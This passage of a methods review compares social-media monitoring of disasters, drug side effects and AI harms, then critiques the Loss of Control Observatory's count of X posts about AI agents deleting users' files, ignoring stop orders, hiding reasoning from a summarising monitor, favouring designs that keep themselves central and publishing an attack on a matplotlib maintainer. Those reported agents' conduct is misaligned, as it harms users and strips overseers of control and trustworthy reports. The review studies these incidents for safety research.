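A newer model would not fix the test data, though. The researchers found no public collection of real tweets labelled with the condition of particular facilities, so they had Llama-2 write 1,933 tweets about imaginary damage to the real buildings. Llama-2 also supplied the labels, which the researchers corrected where they noticed mistakes. They then mixed these tweets with real ones from past disasters, so that about 2% of the total was invented.

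The scores therefore measure how often Mistral's labels matched Llama-2's, not how often they described a building correctly. One invented tweet describes a laboratory where flooding had damaged the equipment. Llama-2 labeled it "flooded" and Mistral labeled it "damaged", so Mistral's answer counted as an error, although both labels are reasonable.

The synthetic tweets also had no typos or slang, and the prompt that produced them supplied the official name of the facility. Real users write "the hospital on Biscayne" or just "the ER". More importantly, every facility had tweets about it because the researchers had requested up to 15 for each. In a real hurricane, perhaps nobody posts about a closed fire station, or the only person who does is wrong. Synthetic data can help find faults in the software, but it can't show how often people report damage or how often their reports are true.

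In *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media*, Jeong, Vishnubhatla and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could work out what had caused what in Hurricanes Irma and Harvey from about 20,000 real posts. The models had to choose variables from a fixed list and draw arrows from causes to effects, such as from heavy rain to flooding. The researchers built the reference answer from a general diagram of how storms cause harm, keeping only the arrows that post-event reports from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) explicitly supported.

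With the real posts, GPT-5.5 had an overall F1 score of 0.71 for Irma and 0.66 for Harvey. Grok 4.3, which could also search X, scored 0.75 and 0.71, while random guessing scored 0.12. These scores somewhat overstate how well the models identified causal links, because they evidently also include credit for choosing relevant variables from the supplied list. On the causal links alone, GPT-5.5 had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.45 for Irma, so it missed more than half of the links in the reference answer.

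The researchers then ran a control that the other studies lack, giving the models only posts with no relevant information about the disaster and turning off external search. GPT-5.5 still scored 0.58 for Irma and 0.41 for Harvey. Every arrow it drew for Irma matched the NOAA-based answer, though it found only 28% of the arrows in that answer. It could not have got these from the posts, so it must have relied on what it had learned in training about hurricanes or about Irma in particular. Grok correctly declined to produce a diagram for Harvey but did produce one for Irma.

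So a match with an official record doesn't prove that the information came from the posts. The fair baseline for GPT-5.5 on Irma is closer to 0.58 than to 0.12, which means the posts contribute much less. The same problem could affect the earthquake study by Ma and colleagues, since a model trained after 2019 may have learned from its training data which towns near Ridgecrest were badly shaken. Anyone who uses a language model to study a well-known event should probably check for this by deleting the informative posts and running the model again, which takes little effort.

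### What makes these checks possible

These researchers all started with an event they knew had happened. Yao and colleagues could search for "Hurricane Helene" because the storm had a name and dates. Detecting an unknown event is harder. One version of the UK flood map divides every square's score by the day's highest score, so it marks somewhere as flooded even when the whole country is dry. Arthur and colleagues intend this version for days when there is already good reason to expect a flood.

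The disasters also happened in fixed places. Kern County's boundaries are the same for tweets, questionnaires and census data, so researchers can combine the three and adjust for population. Filtering by location is also a simple way to remove a lot of noise. Arthur and colleagues began with 17.8 million tweets containing "flood", "flooding" or "flooded". Discarding tweets from accounts without a UK-compatible time zone removed 94% of the tweets and raised the correlation between daily tweet counts and official flood records from 0.21 to 0.55. All the later filters together, including a trained classifier, raised it only to 0.67. No equally simple filter separates a chatbot's users from other people who discuss it.

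Ideally, the damage records used to check the posts are compiled without relying on social media. The UK flood records fell short of this because staff at the Flood Forecasting Centre searched local and national news but also used other social media monitoring tools. They searched only when a flood had been forecast. Against these records, the tweet map had a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.55 at its best balanced setting. The researchers chose the settings and calculated the scores on the same 14 days, so performance on new days would probably be lower.

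The gaps in the records distort these scores too. Some apparent false alarms were tweets about what look like real floods, including one that had closed a slip road on the M20 motorway, so the true precision is probably higher than 0.50. The measured recall may be too high, because a flood that nobody posted about is also less likely to reach the news or a monitoring tool. News coverage probably also favours populated areas, which might partly explain why such a small population correction fitted best.

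NASA's satellites are the most independent source in these comparisons, since they detect heat whether or not anyone posts about it. The match between posts and their data was also one of the least convincing. The 0.78 correlation for Ridgecrest came from comparing tweets with a questionnaire that the public fills in. The studies differ too much to establish a pattern, but a high correlation with other public reports is weaker evidence of accuracy than a similar correlation with an instrument would be.

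## Drug safety: social media tested against official side-effect reports

Medicines are the closest precedent for matching posts to commercial products. People who post about a side effect often name the drug, and regulators keep large registers of suspected side effects that researchers can compare with the posts. A European project called WEB-RADR made this comparison between 2014 and 2017 and found that Twitter and Facebook posts distinguished real side effects from false ones about as well as chance.

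### Collecting suspicions instead of proof

The UK set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, according to the Medicines Control Agency's *Guidance on Interpretation of Yellow Card Data*. Health professionals, patients and the public use it to report suspected side effects to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). According to MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme*, they need only suspect that the medicine was the cause. The agency wants reports of all serious suspected reactions to established medicines. For new medicines under additional monitoring, it also wants reports of mild suspected reactions.

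A register like this has much in common with a collection of posts. The MHRA warns that a reported reaction may be part of the illness rather than an effect of the medicine. The agency also has little information on how many people took a medicine without trouble, so the reports can't give the risk of a reaction or show which of two medicines is safer. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project that collects X posts about misbehaving AI agents, cites the scheme as a precedent for working with unverified reports.

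Most drug reactions never reach the official register. MHRA's *Yellow Card*, an appeal for more reports after a decline in 2018, gives an estimate that people report only 10% of serious reactions and 2% to 4% of non-serious ones. At those rates, if a medicine caused 100 serious reactions and 1,000 non-serious ones, the register would receive 10 serious reports and 20 to 40 non-serious ones. Serious reactions would make up 20% to 33% of the reports but only 9% of the reactions.

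Unproven reports of side effects can still lead to action. MHRA's *Contribution of Yellow Cards to identifying safety issues* lists cases where these reports helped, including nipple pain in people taking labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The drug's patient leaflet has had a stronger warning since January 2019.

The World Health Organization (WHO) combines reports from national schemes in a database called VigiBase. The database held over 40 million reports from more than 160 countries at the end of 2024, according to a profile of it, *VigiBase* (2026).

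### Finding a signal without knowing exposure

With so many reports, regulators need a way to decide which ones to investigate. They look for a drug and a reaction that appear together more often than expected, an approach known as disproportionality analysis. Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, and 500 of them concern a new drug:

| | Insomnia | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 20 | b = 480 | 500 |
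| All other drugs | c = 995 | d = 98,505 | 99,500 |

The simplest measure compares two shares:

**proportional reporting ratio = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]**

Insomnia appears in 4% of reports about the new drug and 1% of reports about other drugs, so the ratio is 4. There is no universal threshold, but *Cardiovascular Safety Landscape of ADT in Prostate Cancer Treatment*, which uses this measure, requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports and a test for statistical significance.

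The European Medicines Agency uses a related measure, the reporting odds ratio, which is (a × d) ÷ (b × c). In this example it is 4.1, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 6.5. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* counts a pair as a signal if the bottom of this range is at least 1 and there are at least three reports. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which analyses VigiBase for the WHO, uses the Information Component, a logarithm of observed reports over expected ones. In the example, the new drug has 20 observed insomnia reports, and the expected number is about five, which is how many it would have if insomnia were equally common for all drugs.

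These measures don't require knowing how many people take the drug. If that number doubles, reports of insomnia and of everything else should both double, and the ratio stays at 4. Differences in how readily people report side effects also cancel out, unless something like a newspaper story about insomnia prompts reports of that reaction only.

The ratio can also fall when nothing about insomnia has changed, so a signal is only a reason to investigate. If the drug receives another 500 reports, all about nausea, insomnia's share drops from 4% to 2% and the ratio from 4 to 2.

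### How Twitter and Facebook compared with VigiBase

For *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (Caster, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018), the WEB-RADR researchers applied these measures to posts about 75 drugs. They worked in four steps:

1. Retrieve Twitter and Facebook posts about the drugs from March 2012 to March 2015.
2. Use software to extract the drugs and reactions from each post.
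3. Calculate disproportionality for each drug and reaction, and also simply count the posts.
4. Do the same with VigiBase reports from the same period and compare both sets of results with known side effects.

For the last step, the researchers used two reference sets. One, by Harpaz and colleagues, contained 62 changes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had made to drug labels. The other, WEB-RADR's own, contained 200 validated safety signals for drugs made by its industry partners. The researchers retrieved 2.0 million posts for the drugs in the Harpaz set and 4.3 million for the drugs in the WEB-RADR set.

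The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real side effect above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The researchers also counted how many known side effects each source flagged before each one's "index date" in the reference set.

| | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, WEB-RADR set | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
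| AUC, Harpaz set | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Flagged early, WEB-RADR set | 31 of 200 (16%) at best | 66 of 200 (33%) |
| Flagged early, Harpaz set | 4 of 62 (6%) at best | 17 of 62 (27%) |

On Twitter and Facebook posts, no algorithm's AUC differed more than trivially from 0.5, the level expected from chance. A method that flags pairs at random will also flag some real side effects early, so the 31 early detections do not by themselves show that the algorithms worked. With AUCs this close to 0.5, a safety team could not have told those 31 from the false alarms. Caster and colleagues concluded that this kind of broad monitoring should not displace other safety work.

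The comparison probably favoured VigiBase. Companies and regulators find many side effects through the same kind of reports that VigiBase collects, so those side effects are more likely to end up in a reference set. Even so, VigiBase's scores were only moderate. Its advantage may explain part of the gap between the two sources, but not why the posts did no better than chance.

### Why the posts performed so badly

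The extraction step probably caused much of the problem. Registers code reactions with MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary, but people on Twitter write "up all night again" rather than "insomnia". WEB-RADR's *IMI1 Final Project Report* found that sensitivity (recall) doubled when researchers added the original wording of past VigiBase reports to the MedDRA terms.

False matches cause a different problem. Someone may mention insomnia as their reason for taking the drug, not as a side effect. Suppose errors like this add 5 percentage points to insomnia's share for every drug. The shares in the earlier example would rise from 4% and 1% to 9% and 6%, and the ratio would fall from 4 to 1.5. A strong signal would then look weak, and collecting more posts wouldn't help.

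Many drugs also attract few detailed posts. Duh, Cremieux and colleagues (2016), in *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?*, found 998 reviews of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin on AskaPatient.com between 2001 and 2014, or about six a month. The FDA's register, FAERS, had 69,003 reports on the drug between 1997 and 2014. With six reviews a month spread across dozens of possible reactions, it would take a long time to detect that a rare reaction was occurring more often than expected. Volume was probably less of a problem in the WEB-RADR test, which had millions of posts, but a post that mentions a drug may not describe a reaction to it.

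People also post about different reactions from those in the registers. Duh and colleagues classed 2.5% of the pain reports for atorvastatin on AskaPatient.com as serious, compared with 38.2% in FAERS. The people posting were about ten years younger on average than the patients in FAERS. Reference sets made of label changes and validated signals will tend to contain medically important reactions, so the WEB-RADR test may have searched Twitter and Facebook for reactions that people seldom post about there. This limits what we can conclude from the test about milder side effects, but regulators most need to catch the serious ones.

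### Where social media did help

WEB-RADR's researchers thought posts could contribute in a few "hot spots": skin discomfort, drug tolerance and elevated mood. A plausible reason is that someone who needs ever larger doses of a painkiller, or who takes a drug to get high, may prefer to tell strangers online than a doctor. The researchers also found that posts would have added to the evidence for only three of the 200 known signals.

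Official records of drug misuse are sparse. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curation and Extraction of Drug-Related Entities from Reddit Platform* that physicians learn about illicit drugs mainly from overdoses, so they see little of ordinary use. Wang and colleagues collected 6,435 Reddit posts about substance use, and a toxicologist labelled most of the drugs, doses and effects. The best model for drug names had an F1 score of 0.843. Effects were much harder to extract, and GPT-4 found only 41% of them. Software that identifies the product in a post may therefore still miss most of the effects the user describes.

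*The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Golder, O'Connor and colleagues, 2024), a broader review, is more favourable to social media. It found 60 studies that compared social media with another source, and most recommended social media as a supplement. Nine reported that it revealed side effects earlier, and seven of these used health forums or drug review sites, alone or with Twitter. This suggests that sites where patients go to discuss treatment are more useful than general social media.

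But the nine studies are weaker evidence of lead time than they appear. Golder and colleagues did not assess the studies' quality, and they note that many conclusions in this field rest on case studies. A researcher who already knows about a side effect can search old posts until they find an early mention. Caster and colleagues also had to count false alarms, as would a safety team monitoring many drugs.

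WEB-RADR also tried to make official reporting easier with a phone app for suspected side effects. App reports in the UK, the Netherlands and Croatia were similar in clinical quality to conventional reports and contributed to validated signals. Few Europeans chose the app over other routes, but reporting rose markedly in Burkina Faso and Zambia after it launched there. Asking users directly may be a better use of resources than interpreting posts they wrote for other reasons.

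### What language models have changed

Language models have made it much easier to extract side effects from informal writing. *Self-Reported Side Effects of Semaglutide and Tirzepatide in Online Communities* (Sehgal, Tronieri and colleagues, 2026) draws on 410,198 Reddit posts about two drugs for diabetes and weight loss. GPT-4o-mini selected posts by people who said they took one of the drugs, and GPT-4.1-mini translated their symptoms into MedDRA terms. The researchers counted users instead of posts so that people who posted often would not inflate the totals.

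Of 67,008 users, 43.5% reported at least one side effect. Nausea was the most common, reported by 36.9% of those users, which is consistent with the clinical trials. Nearly 4% reported reproductive symptoms, mostly menstrual changes, and others described chills or hot flushes. Sehgal and colleagues think these may be unrecognised side effects, but the weight loss itself could cause menstrual changes. They did not compare the results with a register, and they present them as hypotheses to test. Monthly counts of common symptoms rose with the overall volume of discussion and showed no separate shifts, so they provide no evidence of an early warning.

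Even though semaglutide and tirzepatide have distinctive names, posts did not always show which drug was responsible for a side effect. About 14% of the users with side effects mentioned both drugs or neither. Nausea was more common among users who mentioned only semaglutide (39.4%) than among those who mentioned only tirzepatide (28.6%), but the two groups may differ in age, health or dose, which makes the drugs hard to compare.

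*AskGLP1* (2026) adds the missing comparison between Reddit posts about GLP-1 drugs and an official register, FAERS. The ranking of side effects on Reddit correlated at 0.92 with the ranking on WebMD, a patient review site, but at only 0.21 with the ranking in FAERS. Fatigue appeared in 14.1% of Reddit posts and 3.4% of FAERS reports. Raised blood glucose appeared in 0.04% of Reddit posts and 6% of FAERS reports, perhaps because people notice tiredness on their own but usually need a test to detect raised glucose. The pattern held when the researchers used only FAERS reports from consumers, so doctors' different priorities can't fully explain it.

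Reddit and WebMD may agree partly because the same kinds of people contribute to both, as with the earthquake tweets and questionnaire. But the register under-represents mild reactions, so the 0.21 doesn't show that Reddit is wrong about fatigue. A patient deciding whether to start the drug might learn more about fatigue from Reddit than from the register.

*Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) found a similar pattern for antidepressants. For amitriptyline, the side effects on Reddit had an overlap of 0.72 with those on WebMD and 0.47 with those in FDA data, on a scale from 0 to 1. The study suggests that posts may reveal some effects earlier. For sertraline, it measured lead time from the first mention on either site to the first FDA date. However, one early mention is not a usable signal, because a site with enough posts will contain an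 early mention of almost anything, including side effects the drug doesn't have.

These studies weaken one explanation for the 2018 result, since current models can probably recognise far more symptoms than WEB-RADR's software could. They don't overturn the result, because none of them repeats the test. Repeating it would mean running a current model on posts about dozens of drugs and measuring how well it separates real side effects from false ones before regulators knew which were real. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, includes ten studies on social media and similar text, but describes them mainly as work on finding, extracting and classifying side effects. Better extraction would still miss reactions that nobody posts about.

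### What carries over to AI products

Disproportionality is probably the most useful idea to borrow, because it works without usage figures, which AI companies rarely publish. If 4% of complaints about one coding agent describe deleted files, compared with 1% for other coding agents, that agent deserves investigation. The comparison group must do similar work, because almost any coding agent would look dangerous next to chatbots that can't access files. Researchers would also need a standard vocabulary like MedDRA, so that "wiped my repo" and "deleted the project" count as the same harm.

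Reports about a drug can accumulate for years because its composition is fixed, but a company can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight without changing the chatbot's name, which may already be ambiguous. Sixty reports of the same harm in a year would be plenty for a drug. For a chatbot updated 20 times that year, they would average three per version, and combining them could hide a fault that one update introduced and the next fixed.

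Vaccines and biological medicines are a closer match to chatbots, because batches can differ. Reports on these products should include the brand name and batch number, according to YCC Scotland's *HCP Yellow Card Scheme ADR crib sheet* (2020). The equivalent for a chatbot would be the model version and the time of the conversation, but users often can't see which version they used.

Individual AI incidents can be easier to confirm than side effects, though, because a chatbot's dangerous advice is there in the conversation log. A headache leaves no record of what caused it, and most people who take a pill would have had some headaches anyway.

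## The Loss of Control Observatory: misbehaving AI agents reported on X

The Loss of Control Observatory searches X, formerly Twitter, for screenshots and transcripts of AI systems disobeying or deceiving people. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and first results. The Observatory found 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, with nearly five times as many in the last month as in the first.

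They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the user or developer intended. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, where a system is only disobedient or only deceptive. This includes an agent that openly ignores an order to stop.

Not all of the 698 are AI incidents as defined here, because that definition requires harm. The Observatory can count an agent that changed a setting without permission and harmed nobody. It also tries to leave out ordinary mistakes, however much damage they did. The scoring model gives each post a separate harm score, but the paper does not break down the 698 by harm. It describes most of the observed harm as minor, limited or easy to reverse.

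### From 3.4 million posts to 895

The search requires three things in the same post:

**an AI term AND (a scheming term OR a reaction) AND (an image OR a link to a shared chat)**

The scheming terms are mostly variations on 175 base terms, which range from "exfiltrate" to "lie" and "problem". Reactions include "yikes", "wtf" and a skull emoji. Some of the AI terms, such as "cursor", "opus" and "gemini", are as ambiguous as "45" was in Houston, and the search doesn't require a confirming word next to them. A screenshot of someone's problem with a mouse cursor would match. The later stages have to remove such posts:

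| Stage | What remains | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Posts that match the search terms | 3,391,950 | |
| Screening | Posts that a cheap language model thinks may show scheming-related behaviour | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Scoring | Posts that a stronger model scores at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Deduplication | Unique incidents | 698 | 78% |

The researchers told the screening model to favour recall and keep anything borderline. They told the scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to do the opposite and choose the lower score when in doubt. It reads the text and images of each post and applies this scale:

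- **0–1:** irrelevant posts, jokes, advertising, ordinary errors and behaviour that the user provoked on purpose
- **2:** a claim with no evidence
- **3–4:** some evidence, but an innocent explanation remains plausible
- **5:** clear evidence, and scheming-related behaviour is the likelier explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post has credibility problems
- **6:** strong evidence of behaviour that was limited in scope or severity
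- **7:** strong, verifiable evidence of behaviour that was either significantly misaligned or notably covert
- **8:** as for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert
- **9:** unambiguous evidence of serious scheming

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. About three-quarters therefore had the lowest qualifying score. The total depends heavily on the threshold, since raising it to 6 would have left 182 incidents.

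The scale also mixes the quality of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour. A score of 5 can mean a well-documented trivial act or a partial screenshot of something alarming, and someone deciding what to investigate can't tell which from the score. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, at least gives separate scores for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to hide this. The catalogue has only 44 cases, and 25 of them involve both.

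The scoring instructions give 0 to any post without a transcript, which excludes reports from people who describe a failure only in their own words. The model did not always apply this rule, as one of the incidents is based on an email exchange about an agent that had published malicious software packages.

### Merging posts about the same event

Summer Yue's deleted emails account for 112 of the 895 posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues deduplicated the posts in three stages:

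1. Compare the short summaries that the scoring model wrote for each post, and group those with similar wording. This turned 895 posts into 809 groups.
2. Merge groups that share a product and a type of action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", if their posts fall within 60 days and have at least slightly similar summaries. This left 690 groups.
3. Inspect every group of three or more posts and correct it where necessary. This raised the count to 698.

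Similarity ranges from 0, for two summaries that share no distinctive words, to 1, for identical ones. The first stage requires an average of about 0.45. The second requires only 0.15, because people can describe the same event very differently.

Such a low threshold can chain unrelated events together. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one group even when A and C are unrelated. Through such a chain, the second stage merged six posts about Claude deleting data, which the inspection found described six separate events. The researchers call the third stage a manual review, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 among their software as the tool for it, so a language model apparently did some of the work.

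The inspection also seems to have introduced errors. It split five posts about Replit, a coding tool, into five incidents. By the paper's description, two of these are later reports of events already on the list, and a third is a round-up of several agents' failures. The database deletion that appears twice seems to be a well-known case that Fortune covered in July 2025, three months before the study period began, so posts can appear long after the events they describe.

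Some separate incidents may also have been grouped together by mistake. Eleven posts about Claude deleting a user's home folder stayed together as one incident although they span 90 days, and a long span was one of the reasons for splitting other groups. A few mistakes like these would barely affect a fivefold rise, but they matter to anyone using the individual entries.

### Fake, exaggerated and misread transcripts

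Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four ways in which a post could mislead them, and a safeguard for each:

| Risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The transcript is fake | The model rejects advertising, scams, memes and jokes, and judges whether the evidence is plausible |
| The user lies or exaggerates about what happened | The model gives a low score if the context is unclear or the user may have misread the behaviour |
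| The behaviour was an ordinary error | The model assumes an error when in doubt |
| The behaviour occurred in an experiment | The model labels experiments, and the researchers remove them |

All four safeguards depend on the same model's interpretation of a single post. The model can reject clumsy fakes but is unlikely to recognise careful ones. The researchers consider links to shared chats more reliable than screenshots because users can't alter the linked chats. However, many of the incidents involve coding agents, whose work users usually post on X as screenshots.

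The researchers looked into the background of some incidents and suggest contacting the person who posted when more certainty is needed. They also include a screenshot that they say they could not verify. It appears to show Claude hiding its reasoning from a second model that summarises that reasoning for the user.

Several of the published examples rely partly on the AI system's confession. One agent had recommended a design that kept it in a central role, and it "admitted" to a bias towards control when the user confronted it. This is poor evidence of a motive, because language models often agree with a user who accuses them of something. The researchers similarly warn that chains of thought, the reasoning text that some models produce before they answer, don't always reflect what led to the answer. Direct evidence of an agent's actions, such as a missing file, is more reliable than its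 apology for deleting the file.

### What the agreement scores measure

To choose a scoring model, the researchers picked 52 posts, some with scheming-related behaviour and some without. Two human experts scored each post, and nine language models scored each one three times. The researchers then measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

**kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)**

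Each disagreement is weighted by the square of the gap between the two scores, so a 3 against a 7 counts 16 times as much as a 3 against a 4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The two humans had a kappa of 0.70 with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.77 against the human consensus, the highest of the nine models. This doesn't make it a better judge than a human expert, because the consensus was usually the average of the two human scores. An average is easier to match than one person's score, since some of the individual errors cancel out. Choosing the best of nine models on the same 52 posts also slightly inflates the top kappa.

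The larger problem is that the Observatory is supposed to count events, but kappa measures agreement about posts. The humans and the model looked at the same text and images. If they all believed a fake screenshot, they would all score it highly, and kappa would go up.

The test is also weak evidence of precision across the whole collection, where qualifying posts are very rare. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one irrelevant post in 400, the 183,420 posts would produce about 460 false reports, or about half of the 895. A test of 52 posts would most likely contain no such mistake. Reading a random 200 of the 895 would estimate precision directly, as far as the posts alone allow, and reading a sample of the rejected posts would help to estimate recall, but the paper reports neither check.

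Claude also appears in many of the incidents that Claude Opus 4.6 scored. The researchers do not report checking whether the model treats posts about Claude more leniently than posts about its competitors.

### Why the count rose fivefold

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the first and last 32 days of the study. They used two other counts to test whether people were simply talking more about scheming or complaining more about AI:

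| | 12 October to 12 November | 9 February to 12 March | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with an AI term and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Incidents per 1,000 screened posts | 2.1 | 6.0 | 2.9-fold |

Chance can't plausibly explain the rise from 65 to 319. The researchers' regression gives growth of about 47% a month across the whole period. When they controlled for the volumes of screened and negative posts, the remaining growth was roughly 27% a month. A change of scoring model can't explain the rise either, since Opus 4.6 apparently scored the posts from all five months.

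So the rise is much larger than the growth in general complaints, but neither comparison measures how much people used agents. Someone who hates AI-generated art can add to the negative posts without using an agent, and a developer might give agents ten times as many tasks as before and post nothing. Use of agents probably grew quickly during these months. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new models suited to agents before the study ended.

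If agent use tripled and affected users became 60% more likely to post a clear screenshot, the count would rise 4.8-fold even if agents were no more likely to misbehave than before. If use only doubled and posting habits stayed the same, agents would have to have become about two and a half times as likely to misbehave per task to produce a similar rise.

Better evidence in posts could also explain part of the rise. The share of screened posts that became incidents nearly tripled, which may mean that misbehaviour had become more blatant or that posts documented it better. A coding agent typically displays the commands it runs, so a screenshot of its work can provide stronger evidence than a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. If users moved from chatbots to coding agents, more of their posts would reach a score of 5 even if the systems misbehaved no more often.

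Publicity may also have prompted other users to post. The stories of Yue's emails and of an agent's attack on a software maintainer both spread on X in February, within the final 32 days.

The researchers accept that wider use and changes in reporting could have contributed, and they don't claim to have separated these from a change in the models' behaviour. Separating them would require figures on agent use, which the Observatory does not have.

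### The record in summer 2026

The Observatory counted 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), which summarises the Centre's 28 August report. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presented the July figure as part of a record. However, there were more incidents, 319, in the last 32 days covered by the paper, and the daily rate was almost the same, at 10.0 compared with 9.9 in July.

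The discrepancy comes from mixing two periods. The record in Sina's summary is for the 30 days to 7 August, when the Observatory counted 338 incidents, or 11.3 a day. The previous peak was 10.5 a day, in March. The difference is about 23 incidents over 30 days, which could easily be due to chance.

The Observatory counted 158 incidents in June, or 5.3 a day. That was about half the March peak, so the near-doubling in July mostly returned the count to its spring level. Agent use is unlikely to have halved between March and June. Companies may have fixed some faults and then introduced others with new releases, but a change in what people chose to post, or in how the Observatory collected posts, could also explain the drop and rebound. The Observatory cautions that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to post about problems, according to InternetUA's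 *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026).

Sina gives a running total of 1,664 incidents by 9 August, which may include some from 2025. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes more than 1,600 as the number "so far in 2026", but the paper's data begin in October 2025, and The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) dates the monitoring from November. If the total includes all 698 incidents from the paper, the remaining 966 occurred over 150 days, an average of 6.4 a day.

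### An incident that people could confirm outside X

In the only incident to score 8, an agent running on OpenClaw submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". The Observatory found six qualifying posts about the dispute, dated between 12 and 15 February 2026, and merged them into one incident.

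There is good evidence that this happened. The agent submitted its change through GitHub, a site where developers share code, and published its attack publicly. Shambaugh described the episode on his blog. The agent's owner later released its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its behaviour. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the prompt was not explicitly designed to produce an attack like this.

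Whether the agent acted on its own is less certain. A system prompt doesn't show what else the owner may have typed, so the answer depends largely on the owner's honesty. Complete logs could settle the question. As in Yue's case, the researchers don't name the model behind OpenClaw. They describe harm to Shambaugh and a threat to important software, but no damage to matplotlib itself.

This case is unusually well documented, but the public evidence comes from the target, the owner and the agent's own output, not from an official record. The case also gives little reason to think that X provided much lead time, since anyone following the project on GitHub could have watched the dispute develop. The researchers argue that open sources could reveal an incident within minutes, compared with the 2 to 15 days the EU AI Act allows for serious-incident reports. That may be true of individual posts,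 but the Observatory's July count only came out at the end of August.

People could confirm the matplotlib incident because the harmful text was public. Some of the other incidents probably left usable records too. One agent sent about $270,000 in crypto tokens to a stranger, and a public blockchain would normally show such a payment. An agent called Kiro reportedly caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, which would have internal logs. Another agent erased a user's drive, including years of photographs, and the best evidence of that is probably on the user's own computer.

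### Comparison with the AI Incident Database

Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that the AI Incident Database captured "only a small fraction" of the incidents they found, but they give no figure. The claim is easy to believe, because the database's 2026 roundup had only 148 entries over three months, including ones about manipulated election media and driverless cars. The Observatory counted 464 incidents in June and July alone, presumably nearly all about chatbots and agents.

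The researchers attribute the missing cases to the database's reliance on news, which probably explains many of them. But the database's stricter standards must also explain some. It requires at least near harm, and its editors might reasonably reject a single screenshot from a stranger.

An exact figure for the overlap would have been useful, because it can help to estimate how many incidents both lists missed:

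**estimated total = (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) ÷ incidents on both**

If the database had 100 incidents of the same kind from the same months, and 20 of them were among the Observatory's 698, the estimate would be 3,490. The formula assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Viral stories like Yue's break this assumption because they reach both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. False entries on either list would raise the estimate.

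News-based collections can also include the Observatory's own statistics. When newspapers covered the July count, the OECD's automated monitor created an entry for that coverage, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). That single entry represents more than 300 incidents, some of which may also have their own entries.

The News International reports that the Observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious loss-of-control incidents. Companies that provide agents often log what the agents do and how many tasks they carry out. If disclosures included this information, researchers could check individual posts and calculate the rate of incidents per task.

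## Reddit posts about AI harms, and the case of chatbots and delusions

The Observatory looks for one type of misbehaviour and relies mostly on screenshots. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for any kind of AI harm in 5.7 million posts from Reddit, a site divided into discussion communities called subreddits. The researchers, from Google and the University of Edinburgh, flagged about 575,000 posts from January 2025 to June 2026.

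They built the dataset in four steps:

1. Label 124 posts by hand, taken from 90 subreddits that discuss AI harms, and use them to develop a filtering prompt for a language model.
2. Run the prompt on posts from all active subreddits in May and June 2026, and keep the 1,000 subreddits with the highest share of AI-harm posts.
3. Label another 310 posts from those subreddits and refine the prompt.
4. Collect 18 months of posts from the 1,000 subreddits, drop any with fewer than 50 words, and run the final prompt on the rest.

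All the language-model calls in the project cost $3,515, so other researchers could afford to repeat it.

"Harm" has a broad meaning here. A post about a hypothetical harm counts if its author expresses anxiety, dread or distress, so many of the flagged posts do not describe AI incidents. The model then sorted the posts into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, and could put a post in more than one:

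| Category | Posts | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| User frustration | 259,820 | Minor annoyances |
| Hallucinations and inaccuracies | 94,005 | Failure to follow instructions |
| Psychological distress | 82,024 | Anxiety about AI |
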